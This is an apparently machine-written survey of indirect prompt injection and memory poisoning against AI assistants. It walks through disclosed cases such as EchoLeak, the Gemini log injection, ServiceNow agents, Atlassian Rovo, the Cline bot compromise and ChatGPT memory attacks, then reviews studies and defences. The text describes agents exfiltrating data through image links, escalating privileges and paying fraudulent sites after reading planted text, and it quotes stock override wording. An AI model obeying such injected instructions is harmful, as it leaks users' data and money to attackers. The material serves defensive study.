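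An attacker can exploit this by getting an assistant to include an image in its answer. The image's address points to the attacker's server and has private data added to it. The user's browser requests the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker. The user may see a broken image or nothing unusual. A chat window that safely encodes every script tag is still exposed if it displays images from any server. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it.

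Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, lists two more ways to leak data. An assistant with a tool that writes to public code repositories can publish the data there. If an outsider can see whether the assistant used a tool, an injected instruction can leak the data one yes-or-no answer at a time.

Ordinary software controls most of these channels, though it doesn't control whether the model follows injected instructions. An application can block images from other servers and show links as plain text, whatever the model writes. *Trust No AI* (2024) records that Amazon fixed a leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer rendering links. It also describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. A phishing email caused Copilot to collect material from the inbox and hide it in a link, in characters that the user couldn't see.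 Researchers found the flaw in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it in July. Microsoft now says that it deterministically blocks known leaks through images and certain untrusted links, so the block doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

Blocking every image and link makes an assistant less useful, since people often want to open the sources behind an answer. A company may therefore allow images and links from approved sites only, but its protection then depends on how each of those sites handles requests.

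### Email and server logs

Microsoft's Copilot already had a list of sites from which images could load when researchers at the security company Aim Security found the flaw they named EchoLeak. An attacker outside the company sends an employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email as possibly relevant. Instructions in the email cause Copilot to put sensitive details from the employee's other material into the address of an image, which the employee's software then tries to load.

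Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past three safeguards. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the email, which read like an ordinary request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. Copilot's content security policy blocked images from unknown sites, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address for anyone who asked, and the data left through that service.

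Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft added options to exclude external messages from Copilot's context in some situations. Excluding them stops the attack at retrieval, but it also prevents Copilot from using a supplier's email to answer a question about the supplier.

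People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything in the answer, but the employee does have to ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. That goes too far, because researchers demonstrated the flaw and Microsoft repaired it before publication. The Copilot flaw of 2024 had also exposed inbox data to an outsider, but that attack needed a click.

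Someone who never corresponds with a company can still plant text in its machine logs. A web server often records the text that a visitor's browser sends to identify itself, and visitors can change that text. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes how this worked against Google's assistant for cloud customers. Researchers at Tenable, a security company, sent a web request containing an instruction, which went into the customer's log. When the customer asked about the log, the assistant followed the instruction and displayed a link to a phishing page. The customer would have had to open another panel to see the log entry responsible.

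Replacing line breaks, the usual fix for forged log entries, would not have helped, because the instruction could fit inside a single genuine entry. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results*, several Google Cloud services would log text from people who hadn't signed in, so an attacker could have sent the same request to large numbers of public sites. Tenable also said it "should be possible" for an attacker to make the assistant list a company's cloud resources and put the list in a link, but this is weaker evidence than the phishing demonstration.

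Google received the report on 19 December 2024 and said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed the flaw. Its assistant no longer renders hyperlinks in log summaries. The model still reads log entries that strangers can write, so a summary might still mislead an engineer. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes on Google's behalf that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

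The bank-transfer route that Positive Security used also works without a script. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (2026) describes a test that Vissers and Van hamme's security company, Blue41, ran on the Dutch bank's assistant. Blue41 sent a customer two cents with an instruction in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a phishing message inside the bank's app. The attack didn't need a way to send data out of the software, because a customer who believed the message would supply the data or the money.

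### Tickets and agents with an employee's permissions

ServiceNow sells software that many large companies use for internal support tickets, and its Now Assist agents can read and change those tickets. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested the agents with an account that could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. He put an instruction in a new ticket, and an administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent couldn't alter records itself, but it could call on other agents, and one of them copied the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's ticket.

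The access rules worked as designed. By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the person who starts the task, and the administrator was allowed to read both tickets. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on. In other tests, Costello got agents to promote an ordinary user to administrator and to email records to an outside address.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. He agreed that the settings allowed it, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". That describes each setting fairly, but it doesn't justify the defaults, because ServiceNow automatically grouped agents into teams and made them available to one another, and Costello found that customers often didn't realise this. He recommends putting agents with different powers in separate teams and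 requiring a person to approve any change to records or outgoing email. AppOmni (2025) has a commercial interest in presenting the findings as alarming, since it announced a product to protect ServiceNow agents on 19 November, the month the findings made the news. ServiceNow's customers can, however, check the settings themselves.

Rovo is Atlassian's assistant for its ticketing program, Jira, and its document store, Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a file with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo gathers tickets and documents, adds their contents to the attacker's web address, and opens that address with its tool for reading web pages. It doesn't ask for approval, and the chat later shows only the suggested ticket changes. Because the tool makes the request itself, hiding images and links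 in the chat window would not stop the leak.

PromptArmor found that the attack worked even when web search was turned off for a whole organisation, because that setting left Rovo's tool for opening pages available. An administrator could easily have assumed that it disabled both. PromptArmor traces the leak to the lack of any check on whether the agent had composed the address itself. Such a check is a reasonable fix but can be hard to get right. Willison admired how Anthropic had designed Claude's page-fetching tool to prevent leaks, until Ayush Paul found a flaw in the design in 2026.

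PromptArmor, which sells assessments of AI products, calls the attack "zero-click". The Hacker News (2026) objects that the victim still has to give Rovo the file and make a request. The demonstration also differs from the parcel company's case because the user uploaded the file. PromptArmor says that a support ticket would work equally well, which is plausible given the tool's design, but the published example doesn't show it.

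PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It wrote again on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing more and published on 5 August. As of 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix. On 8 July, Atlassian repaired a separate flaw reported by the security company Varonis. In that attack, a prepared link filled Rovo's chat box with the attacker's instructions and ran them after one click. The report earned $6,000. Neither PromptArmor nor Varonis said in its disclosure whether the repair affected the route through files.

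Rovo is on by default in the paid plans, but customers can limit which applications and groups use it. If a company runs several Jira programs on one site and blocks Rovo in only one of them, Rovo's chat and search remain available through the others.

### What real attackers have done

Researchers produced all of these results, and nobody has reported an attacker using the same flaws against a real organisation. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell protection, so they have a commercial interest in the findings. That interest matters less when the product's maker confirms and fixes the flaw, as Microsoft and Google did. Claims about how often criminals use these methods are harder to trust, because outsiders can rarely check them.

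In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mainly from a public archive, and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. In the archive, about one page in 124,000 contained such instructions. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and much of the text had nothing to do with theft. Around 4,000 instances were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify automated visitors and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The researchers then ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. The models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure.

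Google scanned the same archive and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and efforts to deter AI agents. The few instructions meant to steal data were crude, and some were plainly experiments. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying number, so the increase may represent few pages. Google also sells AI assistants, so it has a reason to reassure people, unlike most security companies.

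Both scans started from known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so they would miss an attack written like EchoLeak's email. They also had no access to private mailboxes or support tickets. Their results are therefore little help in judging the danger to Owen.

In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, reported two campaigns that did appear criminal. In one, a site posing as documentation for a programming library contained hidden text telling agents to buy a $3 licence key. Zscaler built its own agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then tested it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money, and four of the models paid. In the other campaign, a site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency. One model accepted the fake site as genuine when the comparison left out the real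 one, and another did when it saw only the fake. No model did when Zscaler supplied the real site.

Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact". The sites were real, but "four of 26" is the number of models that failed in Zscaler's test and doesn't measure how many people lost money. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, though SC Media reports that none matched the small amount the site requested. The site also offered the fake key to human visitors, so even a matching payment could have come from a person rather than an agent. An automatically written summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's evidence doesn't establish this.

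*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes emails that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. Each had a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text for the reader's assistant. Even if the person ignored the email, the assistant might describe it as genuine or urgent in a summary of the inbox. Barracuda also described an invoice whose hidden text told the assistant to add a false task about changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and it advertises its own email protection alongside such warnings, as in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025). The messages are good evidence that criminals are trying this, but they don't show that any assistant obeyed the hidden text.

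The best-documented harm came from a failure at Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. In December 2025, Cline set up a bot, running on Claude, to sort the problem reports filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the bot could run commands on the machine that hosted it. Cline's own *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that an instruction in a report's title could therefore make the bot run an attacker's code. The bot had few permissions of its own, but it shared temporary files with the program that published Cline's releases, and an attacker could use those files to reach the publishing credentials.

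The researcher Adnan Khan warned Cline privately on 1 January 2026 and got no answer. When he published his findings on 9 February, the company removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the credential that was still active to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. Cline found that the intruder had taken no user data and delivered no malicious code.

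LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, which may not be the same as 4,000 machines. The title also states the cause more firmly than Cline does. Cline describes how an attacker could have obtained the credential, but doesn't identify a particular injection that did so. The circumstantial evidence includes a timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, which lists a series of test reports that a suspected attacker opened and closed in late January. The AI Incident Database quotes Khan as saying he ran his test on a copy of the project, so those reports were probably someone else's. Prompt injection is the most likely explanation for the theft, but no published record rules out another.

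Cline says that giving a model command access while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It has limited any future bot of this kind to reading, with no ability to run commands, and it no longer keeps long-lived credentials for publishing the program. The altered release also depended on a mistake unrelated to language models. Cline failed to revoke the right credential on 9 February, and the intruder used it eight days later.

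## Instructions that persist in an assistant's memory

Marta's complaint can mislead Owen's assistant only while it is in the assistant's context. Once Owen closes the ticket and starts a new chat, the text has no effect unless he reopens the ticket or a search returns it. Memory removes this limit. Suppose the assistant keeps notes so that Owen needn't repeat himself, and while summarising the complaint it saves a note that one shop now takes returns at a different address. The note remains even if the company deletes the ticket, and three weeks later the assistant reads it while Owen is handling someone else's return.

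This is memory poisoning. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, contrasts it with prompt injection, which she describes as a threat only during an active session. This overstates the difference, because a stored injection can also outlast a session. However, a note in the assistant's memory can affect Owen's work even when that work has nothing to do with Marta.

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate list of the top ten risks for AI agents, which includes memory and context poisoning (ASI06). According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, this category also covers poisoned document stores and context windows.

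### How a conversation becomes a note

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways agents save text. The simplest is an explicit request to remember something. Many agents have a standing rule in the system prompt to keep whatever seems relevant, so the model may save a note that nobody asked for. When a conversation ends or grows too long, the application may have the model summarize it and keep the summary. Some agents write up a finished task as a procedure to follow next time.

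An explicit request to save a note includes what the note should say. When the model decides what to save, an attacker only has to write something that looks worth saving, such as a change to a returns policy. The note may contain none of the attacker's words. It often doesn't record its source either, so a week later a claim from Marta's complaint can look just like something Owen said.

Some applications load their notes at the start of every session. Others search for notes that match the current task, as in document retrieval, or let the model request a search.

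In 2024, ChatGPT loaded the notes in its memory into every new chat. That May, Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that outsiders could write these notes. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a Google document that filled ChatGPT's memory with false notes when a user referred to the document in a chat. An uploaded image could do the same. Web pages worked less reliably, apparently because OpenAI had made the model more resistant to instructions from its browsing tool. Injected text could also erase all of a user's notes. OpenAI closed the report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability.

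Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a more serious attack, which Rehberger showed OpenAI in June. A web page planted a note in ChatGPT's memory that made the macOS app send the user's messages and its own replies to an outside server, in that chat and every later one. The app sent the data through image addresses, as other assistants have. In December 2023, OpenAI had added a check on such addresses, but only to the web version, and OpenAI released the new apps without it. OpenAI closed this channel in the macOS app in September 2024, but websites could still write notes to ChatGPT's memory.

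### Four stages and a formula

An attack through memory can fail at several points, and a single success rate doesn't show which. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides such an attack into four stages. First, the attacker's text reaches the agent (injection). The agent then saves something derived from that text (persistence). The saved information enters the context of a later session (incorporation), where it changes what the agent says or does in the way the attacker wanted (activation).

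They measure the last three stages as rates:

```
end-to-end success = write rate × incorporation rate × activation rate
```

The write rate is the share of all attempts that leave something in storage. The incorporation rate counts only the attempts that got that far, and the activation rate counts only those that reached a later context. The intermediate counts therefore cancel, leaving successful attacks divided by attempts. This makes the formula true by definition. Its value is in showing where attacks fail, as in these results from a simulated online shop:

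| Model | Write rate | Incorporation rate | Activation rate | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100% | About 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | About 28% |

GLM-5.1 usually declined to save the text, but it acted on whatever it saved and later read. Llama saved almost everything but often failed to act on it. Their totals are similar, but GLM-5.1's depends on the model being able to refuse to save the text. If an application saved notes automatically at Llama's rate, GLM-5.1's total would rise to about 90%, assuming its other two rates stayed the same.

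The full test had 486 cases in shopping, travel and finance. In each one the agent received the attacker's request, and the researchers then ended the session, discarded the conversation and kept only the stored files and notes. A new session began with an ordinary request from the victim. Across five models, the attacks succeeded 41.9% of the time on average. (Multiplying the three average rates gives about 43%, because an average of products is not the product of the averages.)

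Refusals accounted for 71.3% of failures to save a note. When a saved note didn't reach the later session, it was usually because the agent never searched its memory. Notes reached the later context every time when the application always loaded them, and about half the time when the agent had to search for them.

The attacker's aim mattered even more. Attempts to plant a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and only 6.8% for attempts to change a preference. Xie and colleagues explain that a false fact can pass as background knowledge, while a planted preference has to displace the criteria the agent is already using. Owen's assistant may have no reason to reject a wrong depot address in a note, but a note favouring one courier would conflict with Owen's request for the cheapest. Planted preferences may succeed more than 6.8%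 of the time when users ask for a recommendation without stating any criteria.

Xie and colleagues also tested four freely available filters. When the attacker's text first arrived, the filters caught between 0% and 14.8% of it. When the saved text came back in the later session, three of them caught at most 15.3%, and the best, PIGuard, caught 36.2%.

### Where other studies agree and differ

Three of the other studies from 2026 suggest that models get few chances to refuse. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested personal assistants that read incoming email and calendar invitations and save what they learn, without waiting for the user. Across five memory designs and four models, the attacker's information survived in memory about 98% of the time. The few attacks that failed were against designs that rewrite what they read before saving it.

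Dash and colleagues compared two existing agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running the same model, so the differences in their results come from the software around it. OpenClaw saved the planted content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%, because Hermes has a looser rule about what to keep and condenses its conversations sooner. Saved content influenced a follow-up request 17% of the time on OpenClaw, which has to search its memory, and 65% on Hermes, which loads its notes into the system prompt at the start of each session. The combined rate at which planted content was saved and then influenced a follow-up request was about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results.

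In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of what happens afterwards. They tested agents on 155 long series of ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with each task in its own session. In the standard test, the attacker's text appeared once, in a tool result during the first task, and the agent then carried on working. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, on series made up of one kind of task.

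| Memory system | What it stores | Planted text saved | Later tasks in which it came back | Later tasks that served the attacker | Series with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | Layered memory with a core that always loads | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
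| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | A graph of relations between things | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

Graphiti stored the planted text almost every time, but it usually returned only short facts from its graph, and these omitted the text. Letta's last two figures are nearly equal, which suggests that the attack failed in most series and affected most of the tasks in the rest. This would happen if the text reached the core memory in only some of the series.

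These rates are far below those in *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on 1,227 cases and found that planted notes produced the attacker's answer 62.55% of the time. Torres and colleagues also report a high activation rate, about 60%. Much of the gap comes from how the studies were designed. Both of the studies with higher rates planted a note and then made a request chosen to call it up, while Yang and colleagues let the agent continue with tasks that often had little to do with the note. The higher figures therefore estimate how often a planted note works when a relevant request comes along, and the MemoryDojo figures estimate how often one works over a run of tasks like those Yang and colleagues used. The higher figures are probably the better guide to the risk from an attacker who wants to redirect a single payment.

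Newer models are not necessarily more resistant, and planted text that fails at first can still affect later tasks. In the *MemPoison* tests, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer more often than GPT-4o (66.9% against 54.7%). When Yang and colleagues had another model refine the planted text for each memory system, the share of series of tasks with at least one affected task rose to between 30% and 71%. With Graphiti, the refined text worked in only 4.3% of the sessions where the agent first read it but affected later tasks in 30% of the series, so a tester who watched only the first session would have missed most of the effect.

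The attack is weaker when the memory also holds ordinary conversations. Yang and colleagues filled the agents' memories with about 50 harmless conversations before a series of mixed tasks. The planted text then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. But even a small chance per task adds up over a long series, and with Memora, 45% of the series still had at least one affected task.

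### Companies that plant recommendations

Researchers planted all the notes described so far, but Microsoft (2026) found businesses planting them too. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. On some of these buttons, the prompt asked for the summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts among links in email traffic. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one of the companies sold security products.

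None of the companies was a criminal front. Some used ready-made tools whose makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory", which explains how the practice spread easily.

This is good evidence that people outside laboratories try to write to the memory of strangers' assistants, but weaker evidence that they succeed, because Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked or whose recommendations changed. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier reports about its own Copilot. Planted preferences had a low success rate in Xie and colleagues' test, but false facts did much better. A prompt that calls a company an authority is phrased as a fact, so the tactic may still work.

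### Approval before writing

The obvious safeguard is to ask the user before saving anything. Rehberger recommended that applications stop running tools automatically once a chat contains untrusted text, and always ask before a dangerous step such as deleting every note. None of these studies measured how often people would catch a bad note. Someone who has to approve twenty notes a day will probably stop reading them, and a wrong returns address is hard to spot even for someone who reads the note.

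People can also approve something else without realising that it affects memory. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a flaw that researchers at Cisco found in Claude Code and named MemoryTrap. A developer downloaded a project and agreed when the agent offered to install missing software packages. Malicious content from the installation then reached the agent's memory and global settings, where it could influence work on other projects, even after a restart. If the installed package wrote to memory itself, that step may not have been prompt injection by Willison's test, but later sessions that read the poisoned memory were exposed to prompt injection. Anthropic responded by removing users' memories from the system prompt, so the notes no longer carried the developer's authority.

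Software can do the approving instead. Gao and colleagues tested several automatic defences against three kinds of attack. The first uses a single, plainly false note. The second spreads the harm over several notes that each look reasonable, such as one that mentions a new delivery partner and another that gives its address. The third uses a note that matters only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares a month-end report. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of tasks the agents did correctly when not under attack.

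| Defence | Correct without an attack | All attacks | Single false note | Harm split across notes | Dormant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Favour reliable sources when searching memory | 94.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Check each new note for consistency | 93.7% | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Have a model judge each new note | 93.8% | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
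| Combine source weighting, checks on new notes and a filter for unusual notes | 93.8% | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The combined defence reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, though that figure leaves out the time and money for any extra checks. It still let through about one attack in nine. Checks on new notes work worst when the harm isn't visible yet. A check of a single note can't account for how that note will combine with one added next week, and an instruction about month-end reports may be legitimate.

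Torres and colleagues built a stricter gate, AM-Sentry. In its strongest form, a model scores each proposed note on seven points, including its source and its potential for harm. Ordinary code rejects notes with low scores, and another model then checks for signs that the first was manipulated. This reduced the share of hostile notes saved to an average of 15% across three models, but Llama 3.1 8B couldn't handle the checklist and let 77% through. A second screen, which inspects notes when the agent retrieves them, brought overall attack success below 12% for the three models and to 20% for Llama. On the one agent for which they report the effect on normal performance in detail, the similarity between its answers and the correct ones fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

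The result is promising, but the researchers chose the scoring weights by intuition and tested the defence only against attackers who didn't know about it. They also tried a published filter that keeps notes according to their future usefulness, with no regard to security. It admitted 84% of the hostile notes, because a hostile note, such as a false email address for a colleague, can look useful.

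General detectors for injected instructions often miss those written as polite, factual text. When Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for injections, it flagged 85% of those written as commands but only 6% of those written as descriptions or requests. Dash and colleagues found a smaller gap with the best of four detectors, which caught 84% of attacks with recognisable instructions and 42.5% of those without. Retraining or adapting three of the detectors for memory attacks barely helped, and one got slightly worse.

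### Source labels, expiry, separation and deletion

If each note carried a label with its source, Owen's assistant could treat a claim from a complaint differently from something Owen told it. Dash and colleagues recommend recording each note's source and suggest that an agent could give notes from untrusted sources less weight or quarantine them. In the *MemPoison* tests, favouring reliable sources during a search cut attacks split across several notes from 51.7% to 17.0%, but hardly affected the other kinds. The split attacks probably fell because the agent no longer retrieved all the pieces together.

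Labels also need to be accurate. AM-Sentry uses a model to score a note's origin, though the application often already knows the origin and could record it directly. If a summary mixes Owen's words with Marta's in one sentence, no single label is right. The label would be misleading for Microsoft's summary buttons, because the company's text arrives as the user's own message.

Expiry limits how long a mistake lasts. OWASP's guidelines for the category include keeping sensitive data for as short a time as possible. Velida, who works through the guidelines using a small health-tracking application in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, suggests deleting old conversations after 90 days but hasn't done it yet. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* recommends letting unverified notes fade. Neither source gives measurements. The MemoryDojo results suggest that expiry would help some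 designs more than others. With four of the systems, the planted text had less effect as the sessions went by, but with Letta it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. A 90-day limit would also leave a planted instruction in place for three month-end reports, and it would delete Owen's genuine preferences unless the assistant renewed them.

Storing each person's notes separately keeps them out of other people's sessions. Velida's application stores each conversation separately, but all conversations share a cache of tool results. This is harmless with one user, but with many it could leak results or spread a poisoned one. For the parcel company, the customer bot's notes about Marta should load only when Marta is logged in. This wouldn't protect Owen, because his assistant reads Marta's complaint in his session and writes the note to his memory. Separating notes by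 type of work would help there. In MemoryDojo's mixed series, text aimed at one kind of task affected other kinds with four of the five memory systems, though less often. However, users may well dislike an assistant that can't recall their travel plans when it handles their email.

Microsoft and Rehberger both advise users to look through their saved notes and delete any they don't recognise. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted notes, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers became correct, depending on the kind of attack. But they knew which notes to remove, whereas a user sees a list of plausible statements. The injection may also have spread by the time the user looks, because an agent that acts on a planted note and saves a record of what it did can copy the instruction into the new record. Yang and colleagues saw this in all five memory systems. With A-MEM, about 40% of the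 later retrievals that contained planted text included these derived records, even before the researchers refined it. A user who deletes the original note may therefore leave copies behind. OWASP's guidelines warn against automatically saving an agent's own output as trusted memory. An application that records which notes led to which could delete a planted note together with all the notes derived from it.

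### How far the comparison with stored XSS goes

Xie and colleagues modelled their account on stored cross-site scripting. In both attacks, the injected text takes effect after the attacker has left, and one successful write can affect many sessions. Notes that load at the start of every chat are especially similar to a script saved in a part of a site that appears on every page.

A browser is much more predictable, though. An unencoded script that nothing blocks runs on every visit, so the last two rates in the formula would both be close to 100%. In memory attacks, those rates vary with the model, the task and whatever else the agent has saved. A website's database returns the same characters it received, so an administrator can search for the script and remove it. A memory system may have paraphrased the attacker's text or merged it with something true.

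The comparison fails most clearly for false facts, the most successful attack in Xie and colleagues' test. A wrong returns address contains no instruction, so on a strict definition it isn't prompt injection, and output encoding wouldn't stop it even on a web page. It is more like a stranger editing the company's address list. Web developers prevent that by checking who is allowed to change each field, and the parcel company can do the same for facts kept in its own database. If the application always fetches returns addresses and payment details from there, whatever the notes say, a false note can't redirect a parcel by itself. Owen's habits and preferences have no such official record, and the assistant keeps notes about them so that the notes will influence what it does.

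## Defences that filter, label or train against injected text

The parcel company can keep returns addresses in a database that Marta can't change, but a model still has to read her complaint. Developers can filter the complaint before the model reads it, label it as coming from a stranger, or train the model to ignore any instructions in it. Each method makes attacks less likely to succeed, at least the kinds its designers anticipated. Researchers have measured attack success rates of about 1% and more than 95% against the same defence, depending on how hard the attacker tried.

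### Filters

A filter scores how likely a passage of text, such as an email or a tool result, is to contain an injection. The application compares the score with a threshold, then blocks the passage, alerts someone or lets the model read it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined four such filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Google keeps Model Armor's design private. The other three are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks.

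Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also stops more innocent customers. Suppose the parcel company receives 10,000 chats a week, ten of which contain an injection, and its filter catches 90% of injections while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless chats. It will catch nine attacks and flag about 100 ordinary customers, so roughly 92% of its alarms will be false. If the application blocks flagged chats, about 100 customers get no answer. If it sends them to Owen, he reads about 109 chats to find nine attacks, and after a few weeks he may stop reading them closely. False alarms will fall more often on customers whose reasonable requests are worded like injections, such as someone who asks the bot to disregard an earlier message and deliver to the office.

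The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of forbidden phrases. It is similar to escaping in SQL, since both search the input for something dangerous. But SQL's grammar determines which characters a program has to escape, and there is no such set for a language model. An attacker can reword an instruction, translate it or present it as company policy, and a model that understands the new version may follow it.

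A trained classifier handles rewording better than a list does, but it still classifies a passage mainly by its wording, which often doesn't indicate who had the right to give the instruction. The filters that missed most attacks on assistants' memories had this problem. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem, since many of the texts that got past the detectors were not obviously harmful and showed no clear intention of overriding the user. A detector could have caught them only by flagging many more ordinary messages.

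Two other detectors test how a passage affects a model. Data Sentinel gives a checking model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the passage. If the model fails to repeat the key, the passage has presumably taken control, and the application rejects the passage. MELON runs an agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the data, because the second run did not include the user's request. Both methods rely on the attacker not knowing about the test.

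### Labels

Labelling changes the way untrusted text looks. In the system prompt, the application explains the change and instructs the model to treat text in this form as data and never follow instructions found there. Labelling doesn't block anything, so it can't stop a legitimate message. Microsoft's method is called spotlighting, and *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three forms. Delimiting puts a marker at each end of Marta's complaint. Marking repeats a special character throughout it, for instance in place of every space. Encoding rewrites the whole complaint in a scheme such as Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits that a capable model can still read.

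Encoding a complaint this way protects Owen's assistant less than output encoding protects a web page, because the assistant has to decode Marta's sentences to summarise them. Any instruction among them is then readable again. Weaker models may also make decoding mistakes that spoil the summary.

Google tested a version of spotlighting on Gemini. It inserted a warning token every eight characters in the sender, subject and body of an email, and the system prompt asked the model to take extra care with text marked this way. Gemini became less likely to follow injected instructions, and the quality of its summaries mostly held up. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the method worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text, which made the model less likely to recognise an instruction in it. The method would therefore probably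 work poorly against attacks in some languages. Language would matter much less if the model had learned that the marks show where the text came from. The marks themselves do little to stop an attack worded so that the model still recognises the instruction.

Prompt sandwiching is a related defence that requires fewer resources. The application repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the real task comes right before the model's answer.

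### Training

Unlike filters and labels, training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Resistance to injected text then becomes part of how the model produces every response, so the application doesn't have to run anything extra.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, then tool results and other outside text. Using generated conversations, they trained a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that agreed with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted. A model that has learned the ranking still has to identify the source of each text correctly, and Edelman and colleagues found that models often go by a text's style or layout and disregard its label.

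StruQ, short for "structured queries", takes its name and some of its design from database security. A program places the developer's instruction and the data in separate parts of the prompt, with reserved markers between them, and removes any copies of those markers from the data. StruQ also trains the model on examples in which the data contains a second instruction and the correct answer responds only to the developer's instruction.

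SecAlign adds an example of what the model should avoid. Let *s* be the task, *d* the data and *x* an instruction that the training software has inserted into the data. The software pairs a good answer, *y⁺*, which responds to *s*, with a bad answer, *y⁻*, which responds to *x*. For Owen's assistant, *y⁺* would be a summary of the complaint and *y⁻* the address lookup that Marta wanted. Training then minimises

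```
loss = −log σ( β · ( log[p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)] − log[p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)] ) )
```

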